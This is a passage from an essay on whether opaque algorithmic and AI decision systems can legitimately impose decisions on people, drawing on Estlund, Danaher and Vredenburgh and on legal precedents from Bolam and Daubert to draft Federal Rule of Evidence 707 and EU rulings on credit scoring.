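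### You might be correct, but what makes you boss?

In *Democratic Authority*, the political philosopher David Estlund (2007) writes that a doctor's right to treat us "comes mainly from our consent". The doctor's expertise is a good reason for the patient to agree to treatment, but if she refuses, he can't operate on the grounds that he knows better.

Estlund draws this contrast to attack an old argument that the people who know best should rule. Most citizens never consented to their government, so its authority needs another basis, and superior knowledge can seem to provide one. Estlund calls inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy, and replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" By authority he means the moral power to require people to do something by commanding it.

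Estlund's main example is religion. Suppose Catholics are right about what God wants the law to be. If knowing best gave people the right to rule, Catholics would have the right to rule over atheists, who don't believe Catholics know this. Estlund thinks a claim to expertise can justify power only if a wide range of reasonable people could accept it, including some who are mistaken. He excludes crazy or vicious views, so a racist's objection to equal rights doesn't count.

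In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund applied the argument to economists, whom the economist Bryan Caplan thought should have more say over policy. Caplan answered in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best" is a much more satisfactory reply than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that Estlund's test came close to assuming the democracy it was meant to defend.

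Caplan is right that accuracy matters, and Estlund, who compares democracy to trial by jury, agrees. A jailer has a duty not to release a convicted prisoner, even one he thinks is innocent, but he would have no such duty if juries decided by tossing a coin. An imposed decision therefore needs a procedure that tends to get things right and that people can reasonably accept. An opaque system with a good record could meet only the first requirement.

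Joseph Raz's theory of authority is a more serious challenge to Estlund, because it can justify obeying someone who knows better. *Political Authority and Expertise* reports the philosopher Stephen Darwall's objection that Raz doesn't separate expertise from authority sharply enough. A retired accountant, for instance, may know far better than his neighbour how she should invest her savings. She may be foolish to ignore him, but she hasn't disobeyed him, and he can't move her money. *Authority and Expertise* takes a position in between, arguing that an expert's authority can be justified as a correction for a person's own unreliability, but only if obeying the expert doesn't leave that person with very similar problems. For example, someone who is bad at judging investments may be just as bad at judging which adviser to obey.

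Estlund's question is fairly easy to answer when a bank refuses a loan. The bank has the right to decide who borrows its money because it owns the money, and a welfare agency has the right to decide who gets a benefit because a legislature gave it that job. Neither right comes from being good at predicting, so a more accurate system doesn't strengthen it. But the bank and the agency still have obligations to the people they decide about.

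### Danaher's threat of algocracy

The legal scholar John Danaher extended Estlund's worry to computers. In Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), "algocracy" means a system of government that relies on algorithms to collect and organise the information behind decisions, and so limits what people can do within it. His argument has three steps:

1. Legitimate public decision-making must let people take part in it and understand it.
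2. Growing reliance on algorithms reduces people's ability to do either.
3. So growing reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher illustrates the second step with Amazon's warehouses. An algorithm assigns each new item to any free shelf space, so books might sit beside kettles, and workers can find things only by following the route the software gives them. They know that the purpose is efficiency, but they can't follow the system in detail. He thinks it would be wrong to treat citizens this way. If software selects people for a tax investigation, telling them that it finds likely tax evaders isn't enough. They must be able to examine and challenge the factors it uses.

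Danaher also considers the reply that people already defer to experts in government. Few voters can follow how a central bank sets interest rates, for example, but most don't regard the rates as illegitimate for that reason. He accepts that deference is part of how governments work now, but calls it a compromise that we should probably overcome if we could. He worries that giving officials the power to review algorithms wouldn't help much. If nobody can understand the system, the officials can't either. If specialists can, citizens will depend on the specialists, which is the kind of rule by experts that Estlund opposed.

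Danaher's first step is probably too strong, because it would count against much of modern government. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) argues that opacity makes government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations to the public. On this view, a secret method for scheduling road repairs might be harmless, but one for stopping benefits might not be. According to the article, such obligations probably do not apply to algorithms in the usual way. But they still apply to the agency that uses the algorithm, so it matters what they are.

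### What decision-makers owe people

In *What we owe to decision-subjects* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2023), David Gray Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl argue that people who make important decisions about others owe them due consideration. This duty covers both what decision-makers know and how they act on it. A parole board that sees only a high risk score, for example, can't tell whether the score reflects the prisoner's record of violence or the neighbourhood he grew up in. Even if the score is accurate, the board can't be sure it has weighed what should decide his case.

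The board owes the prisoner proper attention even if he never asks for an explanation or has no appeal left in which to use one. Offering people explanations afterwards therefore doesn't easily answer this view, because the board would already have failed in its duty when it made the decision.

A defender of opaque AI could reply that human decision-makers often give people very little consideration. A loan officer with 40 files may look only at income and postcode, while a model uses everything in the file. If consideration means taking the relevant facts into account, the model may give applicants more of it. But the bank can make this reply only if it has some idea of which facts the model uses and how. It could learn a good deal by changing one fact at a time and rerunning the model, as a clinic can with photographs of moles.

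Kate Vredenburgh looks at the matter from the side of the person affected. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, begins with Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which officials arrest, try and execute a man without telling him the charge. She argues that people have a strong interest in "informed self-advocacy", which consists of three abilities. A loan applicant would use them like this:

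- Representation: she tells the bank or a regulator that a lending rule is unfair to people who work for themselves.
- Agency: she learns that her debts are too high for her income, and pays some off before applying again.
- Accountability: she finds out that the bank has counted someone else's debt as hers, and gets the refusal reversed.

People need these abilities most when dealing with institutions that have power over them and that they can't realistically avoid, such as courts, welfare agencies and employers. Vredenburgh argues that people can't use these abilities without explanations. In Washington, D.C., a scoring model called IMPACT helped decide which teachers lost their jobs, and the teachers couldn't find anyone who could explain their scores.

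Her best example is an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid benefits, known as Robodebt. Claimants reported their income every fortnight, but the scheme averaged their income over the whole year. Suppose a student earned 13,000 dollars in the first half of the year, then claimed benefits and earned nothing in the second half. His average over the year's 26 fortnights is 500 dollars, so he seems to have earned 6,500 dollars while on benefits without declaring it. When campaigners publicised the method, people with seasonal work could see why their debt notices were wrong, although nobody had explained their individual cases.

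Vredenburgh thinks people are owed the general rules, the reasons for those rules, and information about what tends to lead to a better result, though she doesn't ask for every detail of a decision. She also thinks they should have free help from someone who understands the institution. When Indiana automated its welfare system, claimants who got a "failure to cooperate" notice no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which signature was missing.

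But Robodebt's rule was simple enough to explain in a sentence. A neural network may have no such rule, and a simplified version of the network may be misleading. Vredenburgh admits that banning all complex systems would mean giving up too much, so her answer depends on what is at stake. She would rule out opaque systems that impose serious harms or withhold something people are entitled to, if the people affected have no chance to learn how to meet the requirements. When the decision distributes a benefit, such as one job among many, she would accept a rougher explanation.

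*No right to an explanation* denies that people have such a right in most cases, even for a specific decision by a bureaucracy. This is most plausible when someone has other good options. A person who fails one employer's screening test can apply elsewhere, and may not care why she failed. But if 20 employers use the same test, she may never get an interview, and knowing why she failed would be very useful.

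### Experts who impose their decisions

Some experts make decisions as well as giving advice. A building inspector can stop a family from living in the house they have just built, and a doctor in a crowded emergency department decides whom to treat first. These cases are a better precedent for automated decisions than the dermatologist is, because the people affected aren't asked for consent and can't refuse.

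Estlund offers an explanation of how such power can be legitimate. He imagines a flight attendant who, after a crash, orders an unhurt passenger to help the injured, but the passenger refuses to accept her authority. Estlund thinks this refusal is void because it is wrong to refuse, just as agreement is void when given at gunpoint. A person with a dangerous infection who won't stay at home may be in a similar position. But the attendant's authority comes from the emergency and the passenger's duty to help, and only partly from her training.

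Consent can also be less meaningful than it sounds. In 2012 Jane Weeks and colleagues published a survey of 1,193 Americans who had received chemotherapy for advanced lung or bowel cancer. Chemotherapy can prolong life at that stage. The patients had all agreed to it, but 69 percent of those with lung cancer and 81 percent of those with bowel cancer didn't seem to understand that it was very unlikely to cure them. A defender of opaque AI could fairly say that many patients accept a doctor's decision more or less as a loan applicant accepts a bank's.

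Still, the patient has a power to say no that the loan applicant lacks, and it affects the doctor even if she never uses it. He has to tell her that there is a decision to make, and she can stop the treatment halfway through if it makes her too ill.

The strongest argument on this side is that refusing to use a more accurate system also harms people. In 2018 the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues compared New York judges' bail decisions with those of a machine-learning model. They estimated that the model could have cut missed court dates by up to 25 percent without jailing more people, or jailed up to 42 percent fewer people without more missed dates. This was a simulation, and nobody can know for certain how the people judges kept in jail would have behaved if released. Vredenburgh cites a study of American mortgages that found automated systems predicted defaults better than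 human underwriters and approved more applicants from groups that banks had served badly. The data came from Freddie Mac, the mortgage company that also supplied the software, so some caution is sensible.

If the bail estimate is even half right, insisting on explanations could keep thousands of people in jail who needn't be there. They would have a much more serious complaint than people who don't know their score. Someone who favours explanation has to show that a readable model would do nearly as well, or accept that some people will be jailed unnecessarily.

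However, the human cases don't justify accepting opaque decisions. The building inspector can point to the section of the building code that the staircase violates, and the owner can fix it or appeal. In 2014 officials in New Jersey isolated Kaci Hickox, a nurse who had treated Ebola patients in Sierra Leone. When she went home to Maine, the state also tried to confine her, but a judge let her go out if she accepted monitoring, because people without symptoms don't spread the disease. She won because she could challenge the state's medical reasons.

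Reasons also help people who never go to court. American hospitals used to estimate kidney function with a formula that included an adjustment for race. The adjustment made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were, which delayed when they could start building up waiting time for a transplant. Critics found the adjustment by reading the formula. Since 2023, hospitals have corrected the waiting times of more than 14,000 Black patients. Researchers might have found the same bias in an opaque system by comparing its estimates with direct measurements, but only if they had thought to look.

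Some officials impose expert decisions without giving useful reasons, and the dispute about double standards is partly about whether that justifies opaque AI decisions. An emergency doctor, for example, may have no time to explain a decision, but the hospital can publish its emergency rules in advance and another doctor can review the decision afterwards.

### A mole and a loan

Suppose an opaque classifier labels a mole suspicious, an opaque credit model labels an applicant a bad risk, and both systems are right as often as the best human experts. Comparing the two cases shows where the argument from experts fails.

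| | Mole | Loan |
|---|---|---|
| Who relies on the judgment? | The patient | The bank |
| Whose gains and losses should set the cut-off? | The patient's | The bank's |
| Who suffers if the system wrongly raises the alarm? | The patient, who has a needless scar | The applicant, who gets no loan |
| Can the person affected turn the decision down? | Yes | No |

The bank sets its cut-off by its own gains and losses. Suppose it earns £1,000 when a borrower repays a loan and loses £9,000 when a borrower defaults. It breaks even when 10 percent of borrowers default, because 0.9 × £1,000 = 0.1 × £9,000, so it turns down anyone with a higher risk. An applicant with a 12 percent risk gets nothing, although 88 of every 100 people like her would have repaid. She can completely believe the estimate and still object to the refusal, whereas the patient who believes that her mole has a 12 percent chance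 of being cancerous can use that estimate for her own purposes.

The first of the argument's four lines, that laypeople are justified in relying on experts they can't follow, is true, but the applicant isn't relying on anyone. The second, that a person can be justified in relying on a judgment without reasons she understands, applies to the bank, which may well be justified in believing the score. The third, that the system is as reliable as an expert, could be true, but it is harder to establish for loan decisions than for diagnoses of moles, because the bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

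The fourth line, that we may accept the system's decisions, doesn't follow in the loan case. In the mole case, "we" means the patient, who believes the judgment, makes the decision and lives with the result. In the loan case, the bank accepts the decision and the applicant lives with it. The argument needs another premise, that anyone justified in relying on a judgment may impose the resulting decision on someone else without giving reasons. Neither the dermatologist nor the building inspector is a precedent for this, because the dermatologist doesn't impose a decision and the inspector gives reasons for his.

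Patients do not have the final say in every medical decision. A patient can refuse surgery but can't make a hospital operate. When DERM labels a patient's mole benign and she leaves the urgent cancer pathway, the software has in effect turned down a request, much as the credit model did. Her position is better than the credit applicant's in some ways. The hospital doesn't want to send home someone with cancer, whereas a bank may lose little by refusing someone who would have repaid. She can also go back to her doctor if the mole changes. And DERM's patients had agreed to let it decide, though that consent is meaningful only if those who refuse can see a dermatologist within a reasonable time.

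## How does the law treat expert judgments that cannot be explained?

People who lose out because of an expert's judgment sometimes ask a court to make the expert explain it. Judges are laypeople in most of the fields they rule on, so they have decades of practice deciding when to accept an expert's word. Few of the precedents they have set support accepting a judgment that nobody could explain.

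### The dental institute's low mark

In 1992 the council that funded British universities graded their research. It put the Institute of Dental Surgery, a postgraduate college of the University of London, at level 2 on a five-point scale, which affected the college's grant. According to the High Court's judgment in *R v Higher Education Funding Council, ex parte Institute of Dental Surgery* (1993), a panel of specialists marked publications and other work submitted for each researcher. The panel gave no reasons, and the institute asked the court to require them.

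The council replied that it couldn't explain the mark because the panel had reached a collective view that nobody could break down into parts. Evans (1995), in *Judgement day for dentistry experts*, quotes the judges' remark that it would take "a great deal more than this" to persuade them that distinguished academics couldn't give reasons for their own judgments. Each panel member must have had reasons for a first mark and could have defended them to the others. The judges also criticised the council for not agreeing criteria in advance.

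The institute lost anyway. According to *Reasons*, a set of textbook notes from Oxford University Press, Mr Justice Sedley distinguished in his judgment between two kinds of decision that call for reasons. Some always do because of what is at stake, such as how long a prisoner must stay in jail. Others do only when something triggers the duty, such as the decision looking aberrant. The institute said its low mark was aberrant, but Sedley answered that the judges didn't know enough about dental research to tell, and that fairness alone doesn't entitle anyone to reasons for an informed academic judgment.

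This is hard on outsiders, because the less they understand a field, the less able they are to show that a decision in it needs explaining. But the ruling is a poor precedent for opaque AI. Although the judges excused the panel from explaining its mark, they rejected the argument that it could not do so. A company that says nobody can explain its system's output is making the same argument, and it may be right.

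Sedley also accepted that a court could overturn an examiner's mark, or demand reasons for it, if a personal grudge had influenced the mark. But such a grudge can be hard to discover. Sedley himself listed two relevant benefits of giving reasons, according to *Regina v Universities Funding Council ex parte Institute of Dental Surgery*, a digest of the case: reasons can alert the person affected to a legal flaw, and they can make the decision-maker concentrate on the right questions.

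Later judges at first took a similar line with professional opinion. In *Regina v The Joint Committee on Surgical Training ex parte Milner* (1994), the court rejected a trainee surgeon's complaint that he hadn't seen his tutors' reports on his ability, because the reports were mostly opinions, which he could dispute but not correct. That reasoning seems hasty, since a trainee might be able to show that a tutor had watched him operate only once. In a 2002 ruling on the legal database BAILII, the Court of Appeal relied on Sedley's guidance and accepted reasons that an academic body gave in a letter after its decision. Such reasons may be accurate, but they could also be mistaken, like those Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers gave for choosing a pair of stockings.

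Outside universities, English judges have become much more willing to require reasons. In 2017 the Court of Appeal unanimously held that a council's planning committee should have given reasons for approving a football stadium on protected land against its planning officer's advice. Lord Justice Elias thought the law was moving to a position where "in general they should be given unless there is a proper justification" for withholding them. Public Law for Everyone's *Oakley v South Cambridgeshire District Council* (2017) concluded that courts still start from the position that there is no general duty to give reasons, but find exceptions far more easily than they did in 1993. The councillors in the stadium case had overruled their expert, so the ruling leaves Sedley's exemption for experts more or less intact.

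### From Bolam to Montgomery

Judges used to defer to doctors in a similar way. In 1954 John Bolam broke both hip sockets while a London hospital was treating his depression with electric shocks. His doctor hadn't given him a muscle relaxant, and doctors disagreed about whether relaxants did more good than harm. At the 1957 trial, the judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors in his field accepts as proper, even if other doctors disagree. The jury found for the hospital.

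Under the Bolam test, a doctor needs colleagues who would have done the same, but he doesn't have to persuade the court that he was right. If no other competent dermatologist would have left a particular mole alone, a dermatologist who did so can't defend himself by showing that he is usually right about moles.

In 1997 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, told judges to examine the opinions of a doctor's colleagues. Patrick Bolitho, aged two, was in hospital with breathing trouble, and a senior doctor didn't come when a nurse called her about two attacks. His heart then stopped, and he suffered severe brain damage. Only a tube in his windpipe would have prevented this, and the doctor said she wouldn't have inserted one even if she had come. Five expert witnesses said a competent doctor would have inserted the tube, and three disagreed.

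The Lords held that expert opinion must have a logical basis, meaning the experts must have weighed the risks against the benefits and reached a conclusion they can defend. The family still lost, because the boy had seemed well between attacks and inserting a tube is risky for a small child.

The Lords expected judges to reject medical opinion only rarely. In one example they discussed, *Hucks v Cole* (1968), a doctor knew that a new mother had an infection that could lead to a dangerous fever, but he didn't give her penicillin. Other doctors testified that they would have done the same. The judges found him negligent because penicillin would have been an easy way to avoid the risk and nobody could give a good reason for not using it.

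A hospital could probably satisfy the Bolitho test while using an opaque system, since its doctors could defend the practice by citing a trial like MASAI. A single decision would be harder to defend. If a doctor sent home a patient with a growing, bleeding mole because a classifier had labelled it benign, he would have to explain why the label outweighed those signs, and he could cite only the classifier's average accuracy.

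Both tests allow doctors to judge one another, and until 2015 English and Scottish courts also used the Bolam test to decide what doctors had to tell patients. Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, had a 9 to 10 percent chance that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician didn't tell her about the risk, because serious harm to the baby was unlikely and the obstetrician thought women who knew of it would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he has cerebral palsy as a result.

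In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to think it significant, or if the doctor should realise that this particular patient would. The court still defers to doctors on which alternatives are reasonable, and held in *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023) that the Bolam test governs that decision.

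Under Montgomery, a doctor has to tell a patient what may happen if he removes a mole and what may happen if he leaves it, but not the reasoning behind his diagnosis. By the same logic, if he used a classifier, he might have to tell her how often it misses melanomas, or that the developer tested it on few people with her skin colour, because a reasonable patient could well care about those facts. The ruling would not entitle her to know what in the photograph led to the label "benign".

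### Experts in the witness box

Courts also have to decide whether a jury may hear an expert at all. In the United States, many judges used to admit a scientific method only if specialists generally accepted it. Then two families sued the drug company Merrell Dow, claiming that its morning-sickness drug Bendectin had caused their children's birth defects. Their eight experts relied on animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and a new analysis of old data. The company cited more than 30 published studies of over 130,000 patients, none of which had found that the drug caused birth defects.

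In *Daubert v Merrell Dow* (1993), the US Supreme Court told trial judges to decide for themselves whether an expert's method is reliable, and suggested some questions:

- Can anyone test the theory, and has anyone done so?
- Have other specialists reviewed it?
- What is its known or potential error rate, and what standards control its use?
- Do specialists in the field generally accept it?

A lower court then applied the new test and excluded the families' experts again.

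*Kumho Tire v Carmichael* (1999) is closer to the problem of tacit knowledge. A tyre on the Carmichael family's minivan blew out, killing a passenger, and an analyst who had examined the tyre by sight and touch blamed a manufacturing defect. His rule was that a tyre without at least two of four signs of misuse must have been defective. The trial judge found no evidence that other experts used this rule and excluded his testimony. The Supreme Court upheld that decision, holding that judges must check the reliability of every expert, including one who relies on experience instead of science.

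The justices didn't expect all experts to have a theory. They mentioned a perfume tester who can tell 140 odours apart with a sniff, and suggested that a judge might ask whether others in the trade would accept the tester's preparation. A chick sexer could pass a test like this without explaining anything. But an official note added to the evidence rules in 2000 requires witnesses who rely mainly on experience to explain how that experience leads to their conclusion and why it is a sufficient basis for it.

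An expert whom the judge admits still faces cross-examination by the opposing lawyer in front of the jury. American experts may usually give an opinion without first listing the facts behind it, but must disclose them if the other side asks. The lawyer may have hired her own expert to suggest questions, help that a patient alone with her dermatologist does not have. In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court named "vigorous cross-examination" as one of the traditional ways to attack weak evidence.

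Cross-examination works less well than lawyers like to think. In 2015 the FBI reported on trials in which its examiners had matched a defendant's hair to hair from a crime scene under a microscope. In 257 of the first 268 trials it reviewed, the examiners had made erroneous statements that helped the prosecution. Defence lawyers had been free to question all of them. But cross-examination catches errors only if someone on the other side knows what to ask, and the examiners' claims were backed by the best-known crime laboratory in the country.

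Judges still take the opportunity to cross-examine experts seriously. In *Smith v Arizona* (2024), an expert told a jury about drug tests that another analyst had done. The Supreme Court held that repeating the absent analyst's statements in support of his own opinion violated the defendant's right to confront the witnesses against him. A witness who reads out an AI system's conclusion resembles that expert, except that there is no analyst whom the court could call instead.

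### Can a machine give expert evidence?

American evidence rules require an expert who relies on an AI tool to show that the tool is reliable, but they are much less clear about witnesses who aren't experts. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) describes law professor Jeffrey Bellin's example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. Bellin says no evidence rule squarely prevents this.

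A committee of judges and lawyers proposed a new rule, Federal Rule of Evidence 707, for machine output offered as evidence without an expert. If the output would count as expert testimony coming from a person, the party offering it would have to meet the same reliability standards that apply to an expert. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* gives the committee's example of an AI report concluding that a doctor had missed a diagnosis.

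Public comments on the proposed rule were mixed. Trial lawyers feared that it would cover ordinary location data and surveillance footage, and others worried about the cost of hiring technical experts. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reported that the Justice Department, which had cast the only vote against publishing the proposal, predicted "profound and non-salutary impacts on litigation". Other lawyers replied that judges were already accepting AI evidence at face value.

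The committee rewrote the rule in May 2026. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, printed the new draft, which would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. In exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof. The accompanying note suggests what a judge should consider, including:

- whether the training data represent the kind of people involved in the case
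- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances
- whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it, and whether the other side can get access to it
- whether the other side has learned as much about how and why it works as a human expert would have to disclose

When nobody can explain a system's results, the note advises judges to find in most cases that the party hasn't shown the system to be reliable. The party can overcome this by bringing an expert who describes how the developers trained the system and by producing evidence, such as validation studies, that shows a low error rate. This is close to London's view that testing can make up for a missing explanation, but unlike London, the committee starts by presuming against the opaque system.

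The committee acknowledges that the lack of cross-examination remains a concern even after a judge admits AI evidence. The other side could call its own expert or show that the system has given inconsistent results, and the judge could warn jurors not to assume that a machine is right. The committee also thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Bellin, by contrast, proposes using hearsay law to address the lack of cross-examination. His approach has some appeal, since courts normally exclude statements when their source can't be questioned.

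Rule 707 had no legal force in December 2026 and may never get any. In May, the committee decided not to publish the new draft for comment until technical experts had reviewed it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that month that no version could take effect for more than three years. When the experts met the committee in Boston in October, they struggled to distinguish AI output from ordinary software output, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). In early November, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

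Ontario may act sooner. Its Civil Rules Committee has sent the province's attorney general proposals that would require parties to disclose which AI system they used, what prompts they gave it and how its developers trained it (Legal 500, *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon*, 2026).

Rules like these wouldn't help a defendant whose judge uses a risk score at sentencing, because the federal rules of evidence mostly don't apply there. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled on the case of Eric Loomis, whose judge had seen a score from a program called COMPAS. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the score because the program's maker kept its method secret. The court allowed such scores as long as they don't determine the sentence and judges receive written warnings about their limits. Of the rulings discussed here, this is probably the most favourable to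 opaque systems, although COMPAS's maker could have explained the method.

### The phone contract in Vienna

European judges have gone further in requiring explanations. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because Dun & Bradstreet had used an automated credit check to rate the customer a poor risk. EU data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and Dun & Bradstreet had told the customer very little.

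In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled that the company had to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the customer's data. A complicated formula isn't enough, because the customer couldn't understand it. The court suggested that the company could say how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and a clinic could test the same kind on a photograph. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

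The words "actually applied" seem to exclude a plausible explanation that doesn't match what the system did. A bank that attached a chatbot to its credit model to make up reasons would arguably break the law. The court didn't say what a company should do if it can't work out what its own system did, but it gave no exemption for that situation.

Companies can't easily avoid this duty by claiming that they only offer an opinion. In December 2023 the same court ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that argued it only supplied a score and the bank made the decision. The judges held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. People subject to a lawful decision of this kind can usually ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the result.

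Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds another right to an explanation, which applies even when a person makes the final decision. People seriously affected by a decision can ask the organisation that made it for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as credit scoring, hiring and public benefits. Article 86 doesn't clearly require the organisation to explain how the system produced its output. A mole classifier usually counts as high-risk under the Act's separate provisions for products such as medical devices, so a patient couldn't use Article 86 to ask about it.

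The Act's duties for the listed uses were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reported in July. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so its starting date may not have moved. But a claimant will probably struggle to rely on it until the rules that define high-risk systems apply.

### What judges wanted in return for deference

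Judges and lawmakers often deferred to experts, but always with conditions:

| Ruling or rule | Whose judgment did they accept? | On what condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Institute of Dental Surgery | A panel of specialists | It used academic judgment and nothing improper influenced it |
| Bolam and Bolitho | Doctors whom a responsible body of colleagues supports | The colleagues' view has a logical basis |
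| Montgomery | Doctors, on which treatments are reasonable | They tell the patient about the material risks |
| Daubert and Kumho | Expert witnesses | The judge finds the method reliable, and the other side can question them |
| Draft Rule 707 | An AI system, with or without an expert in court | The party proves that it is reliable and warns the other side in advance |
| Dun & Bradstreet Austria | A credit agency's automated score | The agency explains how it used the person's data, and the person can contest the result |

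Meeting one condition can partly make up for missing another. The dental institute was given no reasons, but qualified judges assessed it under a procedure published in advance. Doctors may set their own standards because other doctors can defend those standards in court, and a witness with unusual skills may testify because the other side can question him. An opaque system with no qualified peers, no published procedure and no way to contest its output would fail under every row of the table.

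In the cases about human experts, a good track record was never enough by itself. The draft note to Rule 707 comes closest to accepting one as enough, since validation studies could make up for the lack of an explanation. But that note concerns evidence, which jurors are free to disbelieve. When an institution imposes a decision on someone, such as a bank refusing a loan, European judges have insisted on an explanation, and English judges are increasingly willing to require one from public bodies.
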